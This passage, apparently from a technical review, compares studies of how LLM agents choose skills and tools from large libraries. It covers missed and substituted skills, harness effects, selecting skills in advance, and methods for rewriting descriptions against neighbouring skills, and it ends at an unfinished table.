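The wrong-skill column covers a slightly larger set of 86 tasks. With 1,000 added skills, agents in 3.8% of runs missed a needed skill and opened another with a very similar description. Typical cases were pdf-reader instead of pdf and excel instead of xlsx, which may have worked just as well. These substitutions were far too rare to explain why agents missed so many needed skills. The paper's overall wrong-loading rate of 2.3% understates the problem in large libraries, because it averages over all four library sizes, including the one with no wrong skills to load.

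The masking test on ten tasks, in which replacing the irrelevant skills' text with placeholders reversed most of the drop in loading, also distinguishes competition from distraction. When the researchers hid only the irrelevant skills' names and file locations, the agent still read those skills' descriptions but had no obvious way to open the skills, and it loaded 51.7% of the skills it needed. When they hid only the descriptions, it loaded 63.3%. An irrelevant description can apparently discourage an agent from opening the right skill even when the agent can't easily open the irrelevant one. The researchers ran each variant only once per task and model, so the gap between the two figures is uncertain.

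When the researchers told agents to consider skills before starting, the agents named 39.9% of the needed skills in their first reply, compared with 70.6% when the models only had to choose skills. Agents also didn't always follow a good plan. On a cruise-control task, GLM-5's plan was to load three relevant skills, but it opened only the first and failed the task.

*Skill-Use* found the same failure in much smaller libraries. It tested agents with 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills installed, choosing the extra ones at random. Most of the drop came between 1 and 10 skills, with little change after that, which suggests that a long list was not the main problem.

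### Why the two accounts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Song and Wei's "skill shadowing" includes runs with no skill, which Liu, Chen and Zhang contrast with substitution. With about 100 added or installed skills, the share of runs with no skill was almost the same in both studies, at 28.3% in Song and Wei's and 27.3% in Liu, Chen and Zhang's.

The two studies do differ in how often agents chose a wrong skill. At that library size, the share was 7.3% in Song and Wei's runs and 1.8% in Liu, Chen and Zhang's. Some of this gap is probably due to how similar the competing skills were. Song and Wei's added skills came from the same benchmark, which has several tasks on related subjects, such as two on manufacturing and two on energy. A random sample from a marketplace contains fewer plausible alternatives until it gets very large.

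Results also vary widely between models, which averages hide. With 102 skills installed, Haiku opened no skills in 46.5% of runs and Sonnet in 5.9%. With 100 skills added, Kimi opened no skills in 16.7% of runs and MiniMax in 39.3%. Haiku's errors were mostly missed skills and Sonnet's were mostly wrong choices, so the main type of error a study finds can depend on which model it tests.

The choice of tasks and the scoring method affect how large the damage appears. Song and Wei kept only tasks where the skills helped, so missing a skill was likely to hurt performance. Liu, Chen and Zhang excluded tasks only for technical problems, so their set probably includes some that an agent can do almost as well without the skill. They also counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which is more lenient than Song and Wei's pass rate for single runs.

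Part of the difference may lie in the harness, the program that shows the model its skills and carries out its actions. *Skill-Use* ran the same models on the same tasks in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and recorded how often they opened the intended skill:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 70.6% |
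| Kimi K2.6 | 33.7% | 70.6% |

Changing the harness more than doubled the rate for GLM and Kimi. In Liu, Chen and Zhang's set-up, the model normally replies with terminal commands and can load a skill by sending a separate reply or reading the skill's file. The prompt includes an instruction to check for a matching skill first, but an agent that has begun planning commands can easily skip this check.

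Claude Code's limit on the length of its skill list could also matter. According to Anthropic's documentation, the list always includes every skill's name but can take up only 1% of the model's context window. When the list exceeds this, the program drops descriptions, starting with those of the skills the user invokes least. For a window of 200,000 tokens, the limit is about 2,000 tokens, or ten for each of 202 skills, which leaves room for little besides names. Song and Wei don't name their harness, so it is unclear whether this contributed to Haiku's missed skills. Liu, Chen and Zhang's agents did see full descriptions, so dropped descriptions can't explain their result.

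### Close rivals in small libraries

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested the effect of adding a few similar skills rather than a long list. For each of 84 *SkillsBench* tasks, they had an agent search about 34,000 public skills for ones that looked relevant, then added enough of these to the intended skills to make five in total. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, passed 51.2% of the time with only the intended skills, 43.5% when the similar ones were added, and 35.4% without any skills. The added skills therefore removed about half of the intended skills' benefit.

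By comparison, when Liu, Chen and Zhang gave the same model 1,000 random skills, its success rate fell by only 2.7 points. The tasks and scoring differ, but the contrast suggests that a few close rivals can do more harm than a great many unrelated skills. The effect isn't universal, since another model, Qwen3.5-397B, had a slightly higher pass rate with the added skills (33.7%, up from 31.6%).

The share of Opus runs that opened every intended skill fell from 49% to 31%. This fall doesn't measure hijacking, because an agent that missed an intended skill might have opened a rival, only some of the intended skills, or none. Perfect selection would also have had limited value. When the researchers ordered the agents to load all the intended skills, Opus passed 55.4% of the time, 4.2 percentage points more than when it chose for itself. The same order didn't improve Kimi K2.5's pass rate.

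In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) chose tasks that agents rarely completed without the right skill, then added three similar but unsuitable skills and two unrelated ones. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell from 88% to 80%, and its selection score fell from 100 to 90. Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection score fell further, from 98 to 78, but its success rate fell only from 72% to 70%. The selection score is an F1, so it doesn't distinguish hijacking from failure to load a skill. The success rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 runs per condition. If so, Claude's 8-point drop amounts to only four runs.

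A separate test by Zhu and colleagues shows the effect of similarity more clearly. The models only had to choose skills, and the number of distracting skills stayed at 50. When very similar skills replaced unrelated ones, GPT-5.5's F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.59 and Opus 4.7's from 0.87 to 0.71. This supports the view that Song and Wei found more wrong choices partly because their added skills were closer to the needed ones.

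### Selecting skills before the work starts

If agents choose well when choosing is their only job, a builder can make selection a separate first step and show the working agent only the skills that it returns. Liu, Chen and Zhang tested three ways of picking up to five skills in advance. In the first, a model read the whole list. In the second, an embedding search returned the closest matches. The third combined them, with a model writing several search queries and then choosing from the results. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, they got these results:

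| Method | Needed skills loaded | Runs with no skill | Success within three attempts | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advance selection | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% | 1,966,000 |
| Model reads the full list | 62.0% | 9.8% | 51.6% | 547,000 |
| Search only | 58.6% | 13.2% | 46.5% | 503,000 |
| Search, then model | 67.1% | 9.1% | 52.8% | 554,000 |

The first and third methods restored the success rate to about what agents achieved with no irrelevant skills installed. They also used far fewer tokens, because the agent no longer had 1,000 descriptions in its context at every step. With 10,000 irrelevant skills, the full list was too long for a model to read, but searching and then choosing still gave a success rate of 50.4%, compared with 41.5% for search alone.

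Advance selection delayed the start of work and sometimes removed skills that the agent needed. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the median delay was 19 seconds when a model read the list and 41 seconds when it searched first. Tasks needed 2.52 skills on average, but only 1.78 to 1.97 of them reached the agent, depending on the method. The agent could not use an omitted skill for the rest of the task. With ten irrelevant skills, all three methods had slightly lower success rates than letting the agent choose, so a small library may not need the extra step.

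Selecting skills in advance doesn't prevent hijacking, because the selector reads the same descriptions and can make the same mistakes. With 10,000 irrelevant skills, only 52.6% of the skills the combined method passed on were needed. The working agent can ignore the others. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, 86% to 92% of the skills it opened were correct, depending on the model, compared with 76% to 89% without advance selection. But agents opened many more skills after advance selection, so they may have opened more wrong ones in total, even though the proportion was lower.

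### Matching the remedy to the failure

When an agent opens a rival skill, the maintainer has a reason to rewrite the descriptions to clarify the boundary between the two skills, or to remove the rival if it does nothing useful. If the agent opens nothing, narrowing another skill's description is less likely to help, because the agent didn't open that skill either. A shorter list of skills or a separate selection step suits this failure better. Song and Wei's figures suggest that Sonnet would benefit more from clearer boundaries, and Haiku more from help with opening any skill.

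In the masking test, irrelevant descriptions could suppress loading without attracting requests, which complicates this division. Removing unused skills or shortening their descriptions might therefore help even when those skills attract no requests. But the test replaced the text with meaningless placeholders, a much larger change than a rewrite. A shorter description that still has a clear meaning may distract the agent almost as much as the original.

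If agents don't select a skill for requests it covers, more recognisable wording may be a safer fix than a broader description. In *Skill-Use*, putting the whole skill in the prompt helped most when the skill had an abstract name, such as tdd, and helped little when the name already contained useful keywords. An author could add the missing keywords without claiming that the skill does any new kind of work.

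Improving each skill in isolation seems less reliable. Liu, Ji and colleagues had a model revise the skills that a search had returned, without seeing the task or the other skills. Opus's pass rate rose from 40.1% to 42.0%, but the share of runs in which it opened any skill fell from 44.4% to 32.9%. A better pass rate after a revision therefore needn't mean that agents are selecting skills more often. The revisions covered the skills' instructions as well as their descriptions, so the experiment isn't a direct test of boundary rewriting.

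## Benchmark trials of rewriting against near neighbours

Liu, Ji and colleagues gave their rewriting model one skill at a time, so it had no information about which requests belonged to the others. Two methods from the second half of 2026 also give the model a skill's neighbours. In August, Wang and colleagues described Capability Pages, which add new text to every entry in a library at once. The later *Skill++* rewrites each new skill when somebody adds it and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

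### Finding the neighbours

Wang and colleagues embedded the text of each skill in a library of 26,262, split the library into 200 broad buckets, and grouped skills with similar embeddings within each bucket. They split any group larger than ten because a model had to read each whole group at once. A skill with no close neighbour also got a page, but the model had to guess what a router might confuse it with.

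Grouping skills by similar text can miss a rival that shares only a few words with the request. In one of the paper's examples, a logic question needed a skill for chaining "if" statements, but the question contained everyday words such as "stuck" and "stressed". The retriever's top result was a self-help skill for people who feel stuck, and the logic skill came eighth. The researchers call this keyword hijacking and say that a negative boundary must exclude it. But the most useful exclusion would be on the self-help skill's page, and a search for similar texts would be unlikely to group that skill with rules of logic. The page that the model wrote for the logic skill excludes only other kinds of reasoning.

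*Skill++* looks for neighbours in two ways. The simpler one compares embeddings of names and descriptions and picks the most similar earlier skill. The other uses invented requests. When a skill arrives, a model reads its body and writes up to eight requests that a user might make, without naming the skill. The method then ranks every earlier skill on three measures:

- how well the new skill's name and description match one of the earlier skill's requests
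- how similar the two skills' requests are
- how similar their names and descriptions are

It sorts the earlier skills by their best rank on any measure, and keeps the first three.

Suppose document-assistant is added to the office library after invoice-reader. Their descriptions have little in common, but one of the requests written for invoice-reader might be "pull the total out of this PDF". That request matches the part of document-assistant's description about extracting things from PDFs, so the first measure would flag the pair. This seems a sensible way to find competing tools whose descriptions are worded differently, though the paper doesn't report how much the invented requests add to an ordinary comparison of descriptions.

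### Writing the boundary

A Capability Page adds three fields to the original document. The Bazett calculator, which had narrowly lost its own request to the Rautaharju calculator, got this page, shortened here:

| Field | Text for the Bazett calculator |
|---|---|
| Positive trigger | Use when the request names Bazett or asks for a square-root correction of the QT interval. |
| Negative boundary | Don't use for another named formula. See Rautaharju, Framingham or Hodges for linear corrections and Fridericia for a cube-root correction. |
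| Distinguishing rule | Divide QT by the square root of 60/heart rate. |

The original description already named Bazett and gave the formula. The only new information the model could get from the neighbours was the list of four other calculators.

*Skill++* has much less space because its routers read only the first 300 characters of a description. A model reads part of the new skill's body and part of the nearest earlier skill's body, then writes up to 220 characters, starting with what the earlier skill doesn't offer. This text may claim only what the new skill's body supports. The method then adds "Does not cover" and up to three short phrases, one for each skill the search found. If the new skill's name contains the first word of an earlier skill's name, the method also makes the new name more specific. This happened often in the trial, where the skills competing with the guide to Python's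 math module were named math-tools, math, math-help and discover-math.

The model that writes the exclusion phrases reads the neighbours' names and the start of their descriptions, but not the new skill's body, so it can exclude work that the new skill does well. In Wang and colleagues' theory, a correct boundary doesn't exclude anything the skill can do, and their model reads every skill in the group before writing a boundary. The risk was small in the *Skill++* trial because the researchers had removed added skills that could replace a needed one. Ordinary libraries aren't filtered this way, so I expect more mistaken exclusions there.

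The methods also differ on whether a description may name its neighbours. A Capability Page may refer to them by identifier, whereas *Skill++* forbids it. The maintainers of *Scientific Agent Skills* add such references by hand, and 33 of their descriptions name another skill, but they didn't measure the effect on selection. A name points the router to another skill, but is of little use if that skill has been removed or the search didn't return it. No trial has compared descriptions that name neighbours with descriptions that don't.

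Capability Pages take more compute to maintain than *Skill++* rewrites. Compiling the library took about 70 million tokens of input and 10 million of output, or roughly 2,700 and 380 per skill, and adding a skill requires recompiling its group. A *Skill++* rewrite happens once and affects one skill. However, its exclusions stay in place even if the skill that covered the excluded work later disappears.

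### Why the search index leaves exclusions out

Wang and colleagues use different parts of each page at the two stages of selection. The search index holds the original document, the positive trigger and the distinguishing rule. The search returns ten skills, and the router compares them using each skill's name, original description and negative boundary.

They keep the boundary out of the index because an embedding reflects what a text mentions, and handles "don't use for" poorly. An entry for the Bazett calculator that also mentions Rautaharju and Hodges may move closer to requests for those formulas. To test this, the researchers added the boundary to the index as well. The table gives recall among the first ten results (Recall@10):

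| Retriever | Original text | Change with trigger and rule | Further change with boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 56.4% | +7.6 | +0.1 |
| TF-IDF (word matching) | 46.5% | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| BGE-M3 (embedding) | 57.3% | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 56.9% | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.2% | +3.5 | −1.2 |

All three embedding models did slightly but consistently worse with the boundary in the index, and the smallest model's loss was larger than its gain from the trigger and rule. Word matching did no worse on average, which is a little surprising because it ignores negation. Perhaps the extra words matched about as many right requests as wrong ones.

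*E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) describes the same weakness when the exclusion is in the request. If a user asks for one thing and rules out another, an embedding search may still favour documents about the excluded thing, because its words appear in the request. The paper's remedy is to score the excluded part separately and subtract that score.

The trigger and rule improved search slightly, by an average of 2.94 points, but that average depends heavily on BM25, for which the paper gives two different baselines. BM25's original Recall@10 is 56.4% in the main results, but the figures for the six separate datasets average 62.3%. With the higher baseline, BM25's gain falls from 7.6 points to 1.7, and the average gain across all five retrievers also falls to about 1.7.

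### Did the boundary help agents finish tasks?

Wang and colleagues tested the boundary at the second stage by keeping the ten candidates the same and changing only whether the router could read each skill's boundary. A model then used the chosen skill to answer the question. Letting the router read the boundaries raised the success rate by an average of 3.62 points across four models and six sets of questions. Each model gained between 2.9 and 4.5 points, with a 95% interval entirely above zero.

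The gain varied more between subjects, with 7.5 points on programming tasks and 0.5 on logic problems. On the medical calculations that supplied the Bazett example, it was only 1.3 points, although the right calculator was always among the ten candidates. A language model given a request that mentions "Bazett" can probably find the skill with "Bazett" in its name, even if an embedding search ranks another skill higher.

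The study measured solved tasks rather than correct selections, so its results don't show how much hijacking the boundary prevented. Better selection alone is unlikely to explain the results on ToolQA, a set of questions that need tools. The search returned the right skill for only 14% of the questions, yet the boundary raised success by 5.5 percentage points. If the whole gain came from choosing the right skill, the boundary must have turned failure into success on more than a third of the questions for which the search returned that skill. It may instead have steered the router away from harmful skills when the right one was missing. The cards with a boundary were also longer, and the researchers didn't test cards with the same amount of other useful text, such as the positive trigger.

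### Rewriting new skills as a library grows

The main *Skill++* trial used 198 programming requests, each needing three to five skills. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose five skills per request, and the main score was full coverage, meaning that every needed skill was among the five.

With 87 skills in the library, full coverage was 92.5% with the original descriptions and 97.5% with the rewrites. At 731 skills, it fell to 36.4% with the originals and 76.3% with the rewrites, a gap of 39.9 points (95% interval 32.3 to 47.5). The rewrites also cut the share of once-correct requests that failed by the end, from 54% to 19%.

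Models sorted the needed skills that the router missed at 731 skills by cause:

| Cause | Original text | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution by a similar skill | 92 | 13 |
| Crowding by other skills | 83 | 40 |
| Other | 25 | 9 |
| Total | 200 | 62 |

Substitution, the closest of these to hijacking by a near neighbour, almost disappeared. Crowding fell by about half. General-purpose skills, such as python-best-practices, caused 47 crowding errors before the rewriting and 23 after, so narrower text reduced the problem of overly general skills but didn't solve it.

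The researchers also tried each part of the method separately:

| Part | Gain in full coverage when added alone | Loss when removed from the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Description that stresses the difference | 17.2 points | 19.7 points |
| Exclusion clause | 13.1 points | 11.7 points |
| Clearer name | 6.6 points | 14.7 points |

Adding only the exclusion clause to the original descriptions produced the 13.1-point gain. That is much better evidence about such clauses than Kang's small test, in which "not for" labels were associated with lower accuracy. The clauses mainly reduced crowding, while the new descriptions and names mainly reduced substitution. Clearer names had little effect by themselves but helped more when combined with the other two changes, perhaps because a better name can't help much while the descriptions still look alike.

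### Only the rivals changed

*Skill++* rewrote only the 679 skills added as competition, none of which the 198 requests needed. The skills that the requests did need kept their original text. Anything that makes an added skill less likely to be chosen therefore improves the main score, even a description so narrow that nobody could find the skill.

In another of the paper's tests, the researchers added 679 random skills instead of similar ones, and the original descriptions reached 84.3%. This suggests that an edit that made every similar skill look irrelevant might have scored above 76.3% while ruining the new skills.

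The researchers checked whether the method achieved its main score by making new skills generally harder to select. They used 1,864 requests written from the bodies of 673 rewritten skills. The share of requests for which the intended skill ranked first rose from 51.9% to 56.9%, with an interval of 2.1 to 8.1 points for the gain, so a general drop in selection does not explain the main score.

The check somewhat favours the new descriptions, though, because both they and the requests came from the skills' bodies and may share wording that the original descriptions lacked. It also covers only the complete method, so it can't show whether the exclusion clauses made new skills lose some of their own requests while the better descriptions gained them a larger number. Even after the rewrite, new skills did not rank first for 43% of their own requests.

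### Which descriptions to rewrite, and for which router

*Skill++* also tested the opposite approach, in which the new skill keeps its text and a model rewrites the three most similar earlier skills. In the office, that would mean editing invoice-reader to defend it against document-assistant. A third approach rewrites each new skill from its own body without showing the model any neighbours. These are the full-coverage scores at 731 skills:

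| Router | Original text | Earlier skills rewritten | New skills rewritten from their own text | New skills rewritten against neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.4% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49.0% | 61.6% | not tested | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59.6% | 57.6% | 63.1% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.7% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.8% | 81.3% | 78.8% | 88.4% |

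Rewriting the earlier skills' descriptions helped some routers, but had little effect on others or slightly harmed them. This favours fixing the description of the skill that takes the requests over that of the skill that loses them. But rewriting the earlier skills was at a disadvantage, because it left inaccurate descriptions on the new skills and could rewrite the same earlier skill many times.

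Better routers gained less from the full method. GPT-5.6 Sol with the original text did as well as Claude Haiku 4.5 with the rewritten text, so paying for a stronger model could bring much the same improvement. Sol still gained 11.6 points from the rewrites, and a rewrite adds no cost to later requests.

Capability Pages reached 60.1% in the same trial, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the router. Most of their loss came from the search, which passed only ten skills to a router that had to find up to five, so I wouldn't use this score to judge the quality of the boundaries. A retriever that the researchers retrained as the library grew reached 67.8%. It used the original descriptions and passed on 50 candidates. The rewrites beat this retriever by 8.4 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 14.5.

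### Larger libraries and a working agent

Full coverage also rose on two other sets of requests, from 15.6% to 30.0% on one and from 19.8% to 38.7% on the other, but most requests still failed in libraries of about 2,000 skills. A builder with a library that size would presumably need better search or fewer skills as well as better descriptions.

*Skill++* also installed its libraries in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and scored the first five skills that the agent named. With 731 skills, full coverage rose from 7.6% to 39.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna but only from 70.7% to 73.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's test raised Codex's limit on the skill list to fit every entry, so a user with the normal limit might see less benefit.

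Better selection led to few extra finished tasks. The researchers ran the agent's code against hidden tests for 150 requests, using the 87-skill library. Luna's full coverage rose from 33.3% to 77.3%, but its pass rate rose by only 4 points, or about six tasks. Sol gained 6 points in coverage and finished about one more task. Both models could probably write much of this code without the right guide. The researchers did not run this test with 731 skills, where the rewrites had greatly improved Luna's selection.

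The selection results look stable. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the router, shuffling the displayed skills raised full coverage by 1 point, and repeating identical inputs lowered it by 1 point. Adding the skills in a different order, which meant rewriting them against different predecessors, lowered it by 3 points. These shifts are small compared with the 14-point gain from rewriting with that router.

### Rewriting from a tool's own text

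Reading neighbouring skills when rewriting a description seems to help most when the library contains similar ones. In the *Skill++* library of similar skills, rewriting from each skill's own body alone gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only a fifth of the full method's gain. In the library with random additions, the same rewriting gave about three-fifths of the gain, raising full coverage from 84.3% to 89.6%, compared with 93.3% for the full method. Writing the description against the nearest earlier skill beat writing it against a random one by 9.5 points and beat a plain summary by 8.7 points.

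An exclusion written without seeing a tool's neighbours can fail to distinguish the tool from them. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite a tool's description using only its name, parameters and existing text. Early in training, the model also saw summaries of other agents' attempts to use the tools, including their errors, but later it mostly worked without them. It learned to state when not to use a tool. For a service originally described only as "Get Walk Score", it added the valid ranges for latitude and longitude and ruled out real-time traffic data and historical trends. Those exclusions may be true, but they wouldn't help a router choose between this service and another that rates walkability.

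The rewrites nevertheless helped agents a lot. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 33.5% to 44.6% on tasks with several steps, but only from 59.2% to 60.7% on single-step tasks. With all 54 tools of a film database available, it rose from 49.5% to 74.9%. Some of that gain may well come from better selection, since tools from one service often resemble each other. But a task also failed if the agent filled in a parameter wrongly, and the new descriptions explained parameters much better than the old ones, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from selection.

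Guo and colleagues also added up to 150 tools to the candidate list, and their descriptions kept a clear lead. Ninety per cent of the added tools were random ones from other categories, which they chose "to avoid making API selection too hard". The test shows that own-text rewriting can work among many mostly unrelated tools, but it provides little evidence about near neighbours.

Additions written from a tool's own text improve search less, and less consistently. In *Tools are under-documented*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) expanded the entries in a collection of 43,000 tools with tags, limitations and advice on when to use each tool. Recall@10 rose from 46.4% to 48.2% for BM25, but fell by about a point for two of the larger embedding models. Another approach, which *Re-Invoke* (2024) applied to tools, adds invented requests to each entry. When Wang and colleagues added five requests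 per skill, the small Qwen embedding model's score fell by half a point, whereas adding their own trigger and rule raised it by 0.8.

That comparison doesn't prove that the trigger and rule worked because the model had read the neighbours. The two fields are also a different kind of text from a list of requests, and the comparison didn't include a version of them written without the neighbours. In a separate test on mostly Chinese requests, the fields raised a ranking score from 66.5 to 73.1, where 100 would mean the right skill always came first. The paper's condensed prompt for this test describes one skill and mentions no neighbours, so some of the improvement in search may come from describing each skill better.

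Editing only some entries in a tool index can make the other tools harder to retrieve. In *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index*, Chakraborty (2026) took a catalogue of 3,180 tools and added one past request to the entry of each tool that had any. For requests that needed one of a set of tools with no past requests, the share with a right tool in the top five fell from 73.3% to 42.9%. For the other requests, it rose only from 65.8% to 67.1%.

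The form of the added text seems to matter more than its content. When past requests were stored as separate entries, the figure for the unused tools was 40.0%. It was 42.4% when Chakraborty replaced them with requests belonging to other tools, but 64.0% with other tools' documentation. Requests may simply match text that looks like a request, though the added and tested requests came from the same source, which could exaggerate the effect. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by compiling their whole library. If a team added triggers to only half its skills, the other half could become harder to retrieve, so the team should test both halves.

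A better description can also draw requests away from tools that do the same job. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared equivalent tool servers and found that one whose description met the study's standards got 72% of selections, compared with 20% in an even split. Rewriting only one tool's description can therefore shift requests between equivalent tools without correcting any errors.

All of these rewrites start from what tools and skills contain, so the model has to predict what users will ask for. Zhou and colleagues start from requests that a router sent to the wrong skill. This requires labelled examples, but it shows which skills the router confuses with each other.

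## Evidence from assistants in use

A team that runs an assistant can collect the requests its router gets wrong and use them to rewrite descriptions. Zhou and colleagues did this for the Microsoft chat agent. *SkillChain* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for a shopping assistant at Taobao and Tmall, two of Alibaba's online stores. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026) studies selection in a productivity assistant from Superhuman, which makes Grammarly.

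These assistants all have real users, but many of the test requests didn't come from them. Experts at Microsoft invented their requests, the Alibaba team sampled live traffic, and Gillespie and Perry used both invented and real requests. Zhou and colleagues also tried their method on the public ToolBench collection. All the selection scores come from stored requests with labelled answers, so they don't directly show how rewriting descriptions affected users.

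### Rewriting from logged errors

The Microsoft agent has nine skills, for jobs such as finding people, searching the web, scheduling meetings and writing status reports. Zhou and colleagues improve one description at a time:

1. A language model writes a first draft from the skill's name.
2. The router handles a set of labelled training requests, and the program collects those that the skill wrongly received and those that it wrongly missed.
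3. The model reads the current description, up to five errors of each kind and some correctly routed requests. It looks for a pattern in the errors and rewrites the description.
4. The program repeats the test and the rewrite up to ten times, stopping early if the skill's F1 on the training requests reaches 90%. It keeps the description with the best training score.

In the paper's illustration, the skills PeopleSearch and GetUserManager have nearly identical descriptions, and a request meant for GetUserManager goes to PeopleSearch. The model is given that error and rewrites GetUserManager's description to distinguish it from PeopleSearch's. The request then goes to the right skill.

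On the 372 invented test requests, the automatic descriptions averaged 79.2% F1, and the ones Microsoft's staff had tuned by hand averaged 79.4%. Tuning by hand took 120 minutes, while the program took 3.8 minutes. That comparison comes from one skill and one applied scientist, and a team without labelled training requests would also have to prepare them.

### Equal scores and fewer captures

Matching the hand-tuned text is less informative than it sounds, because the researchers replaced only one of the nine hand-written descriptions at a time and measured F1 for the whole agent. The 79.2% is an average over nine such tests, and nobody tested all nine automatic descriptions together. A single description can't change the overall score much. Even the first drafts, which the model wrote knowing little more than each skill's name, averaged 78.4%.

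The first drafts for seven of the nine skills were never rewritten, because they already scored at least 90% on the training requests. The other two skills provide better evidence that rewriting from errors works. Rewriting the draft for the internal-knowledge skill raised the agent's F1 from 77.1% to 81.0%, and rewriting the one for WorkbackPlan, which produces structured plans, raised it from 78.3% to 79.7%.

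None of this shows that the program reduced the hijack rate. Staff had already corrected the hand-tuned descriptions after watching them fail, so the program may have saved labour without preventing any more captures. The F1 scores don't separate captures from missed requests, so they can't show whether captures fell.

Automatically written descriptions can also make an agent perform much worse. When the researchers limited training to 20 requests that needed the skill and 20 that didn't, the agent's F1 was 66.7% with the new description for GetUserManager, against 78.9% with the first draft. They attribute this to random variation in the live system, but the 12-point drop is far larger than the variation between their other runs. A team should therefore test each new description on fresh requests before installing it.

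### One rewrite or many

Most of the method's complexity was unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues tried a single rewrite in which the model saw all the training errors at once, and this also averaged 79.2% on the Microsoft agent. On ToolBench, with candidates retrieved by search, a single rewrite raised F1 by 4.45 points, compared with 4.65 for up to ten rounds and 5.07 for up to thirty.

Showing the model only the requests a tool had wrongly received gave almost the same gain on ToolBench as showing it only the requests the tool had missed. Five training requests of each kind worked about as well as twenty, although the tools compared were somewhat different.

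The researchers also tried editing the rival's description along with the tool's own. On ToolBench, the gain was 4.54 points with this extra edit and 4.51 without it. These scores are for the tool the method was meant to fix, so they may not show whether the rival gained or lost any of its own requests. On the Microsoft agent, the extra edit lowered the average by 0.1 points, but that average is not very informative if seven skills again stopped before any rewriting. For the two skills that had needed rewriting, the extra edit made one result 1.8 points worse and the other 0.7 points better.

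A team with hundreds of tools could save effort by starting with those that have the lowest F1 scores. Among the 48 ToolBench tools whose descriptions the researchers rewrote, those with an initial training F1 below 65% gained 6.3 points on new requests, while the rest gained 0.6.

### Fixed and retrieved pools

The benefit on ToolBench depended heavily on where the candidates came from:

| | Fixed pool | Retrieved pool |
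|---|---|---|
| Candidates for each request | 3 to 15 tools listed in the benchmark | 20 tools found by searching about 16,000 |
| F1 with the original text | about 91% | about 70% |
| Change with a first draft, before any error feedback | −0.8 to −1.4 points | +1.5 to +2.1 points |
| Gain after rewriting from errors | 0.6 to 0.9 points | 3.7 to 4.5 points |

Part of this difference arises because a score of 91% leaves less room for improvement than a score of 70%. A gain of 0.9 points closes a tenth of the gap between 91% and a perfect score, while a gain of 4.5 points closes about 15% of the gap from 70%. ToolBench's original descriptions are brief notes for programmers, so a team that has already written careful descriptions should expect to gain less.

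The first drafts helped when tools had to be found by search, but did harm when the model chose from a short fixed list. A search can only find a tool whose entry resembles the request, and a fuller description gives it more to match. With a short fixed list, the model sees every tool anyway, and a draft written without knowledge of the errors may blur distinctions that the original name and note made clear. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they advise against relying on such drafts when the pool is small and fixed.

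Descriptions tuned for a fixed pool also did poorly when the researchers added a search stage to pick the candidate tools. They raised F1 by only 0.4 to 1.0 points, compared with 3.7 to 4.5 for descriptions tuned on retrieved candidates. The real gap is probably smaller, because the low figures are averages over 100 tools, while the high ones cover only the 43 to 48 tools that the search had returned for at least one request that didn't need them. If the other tools had nothing to gain, the high figures fall to between 1.6 and 2.2 points over all 100 tools, and the fixed-pool descriptions kept between a quarter and a half of the benefit. A team that adds a search stage to its assistant should still test its descriptions again.

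### Training scores as a sign of overlap

No wording can improve the choice between two skills that serve the same requests equally well, so it would help to recognise such pairs early. Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the rise in F1 on the training requests with the rise on requests the model never saw. If two skills overlap, the people labelling requests have to assign the shared ones somewhat arbitrarily. A model can write a description that fits those labels, but the description won't predict the labels of new requests, so F1 rises on the training requests and barely changes on the unseen ones.

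Their examples are the two rewritten skills in the Microsoft agent. Training F1 rose from 58.1% to 88.9% for the internal-knowledge skill and from 66.7% to 94.7% for WorkbackPlan. The researchers say neither rewrite beat the hand-tuned text on the test requests, and they blame overlap with PeopleSearch and the status-report skill.

These two cases don't support the reasoning well, though it is sensible. In the paper's results, both rewritten descriptions scored slightly higher than the hand-tuned ones, at 81.0% and 79.7% against 79.4%. The comparison also mixes two scales, because the training score is for one skill and the test score is for the whole agent. If all nine skills counted equally, a 31-point rise in one would raise the agent's score by about 3.4 points, and the internal-knowledge skill raised it by 3.9.

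On ToolBench, by contrast, tools that improved a lot in training usually improved on new requests too, and only 2 of 48 had a large gain in training but little on new requests. An appendix to the paper attributes the Microsoft result to small amounts of training data. A large gap is therefore a reason to read the misrouted requests and check whether both skills could have handled them, but it doesn't establish that the skills overlap.

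### General tools in a large catalogue

Gillespie and Perry studied a much larger catalogue, with 584 tools in 110 bundles, which the paper calls agents. One bundle has more than 15 tools for Gmail, and another only reports the weather. The catalogue has several email clients, project trackers and writing aids, so many requests have more than one valid tool, and any valid tool counts as correct under the labels.

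GPT-4o wrote 4,105 requests. When a request named the product it needed, models scored above 90% at every catalogue size, so the paper concentrates on those that don't, such as a request to email the team about a deadline. The researchers also took 1,435 requests from live traffic, which three linguists labelled. They capped the number for each bundle at 100, so this sample doesn't reflect how often users ask for each thing. The table gives F1 for requests that don't name a product:

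| Requests and model | 120 tools | 584 tools | 584 tools, with a shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
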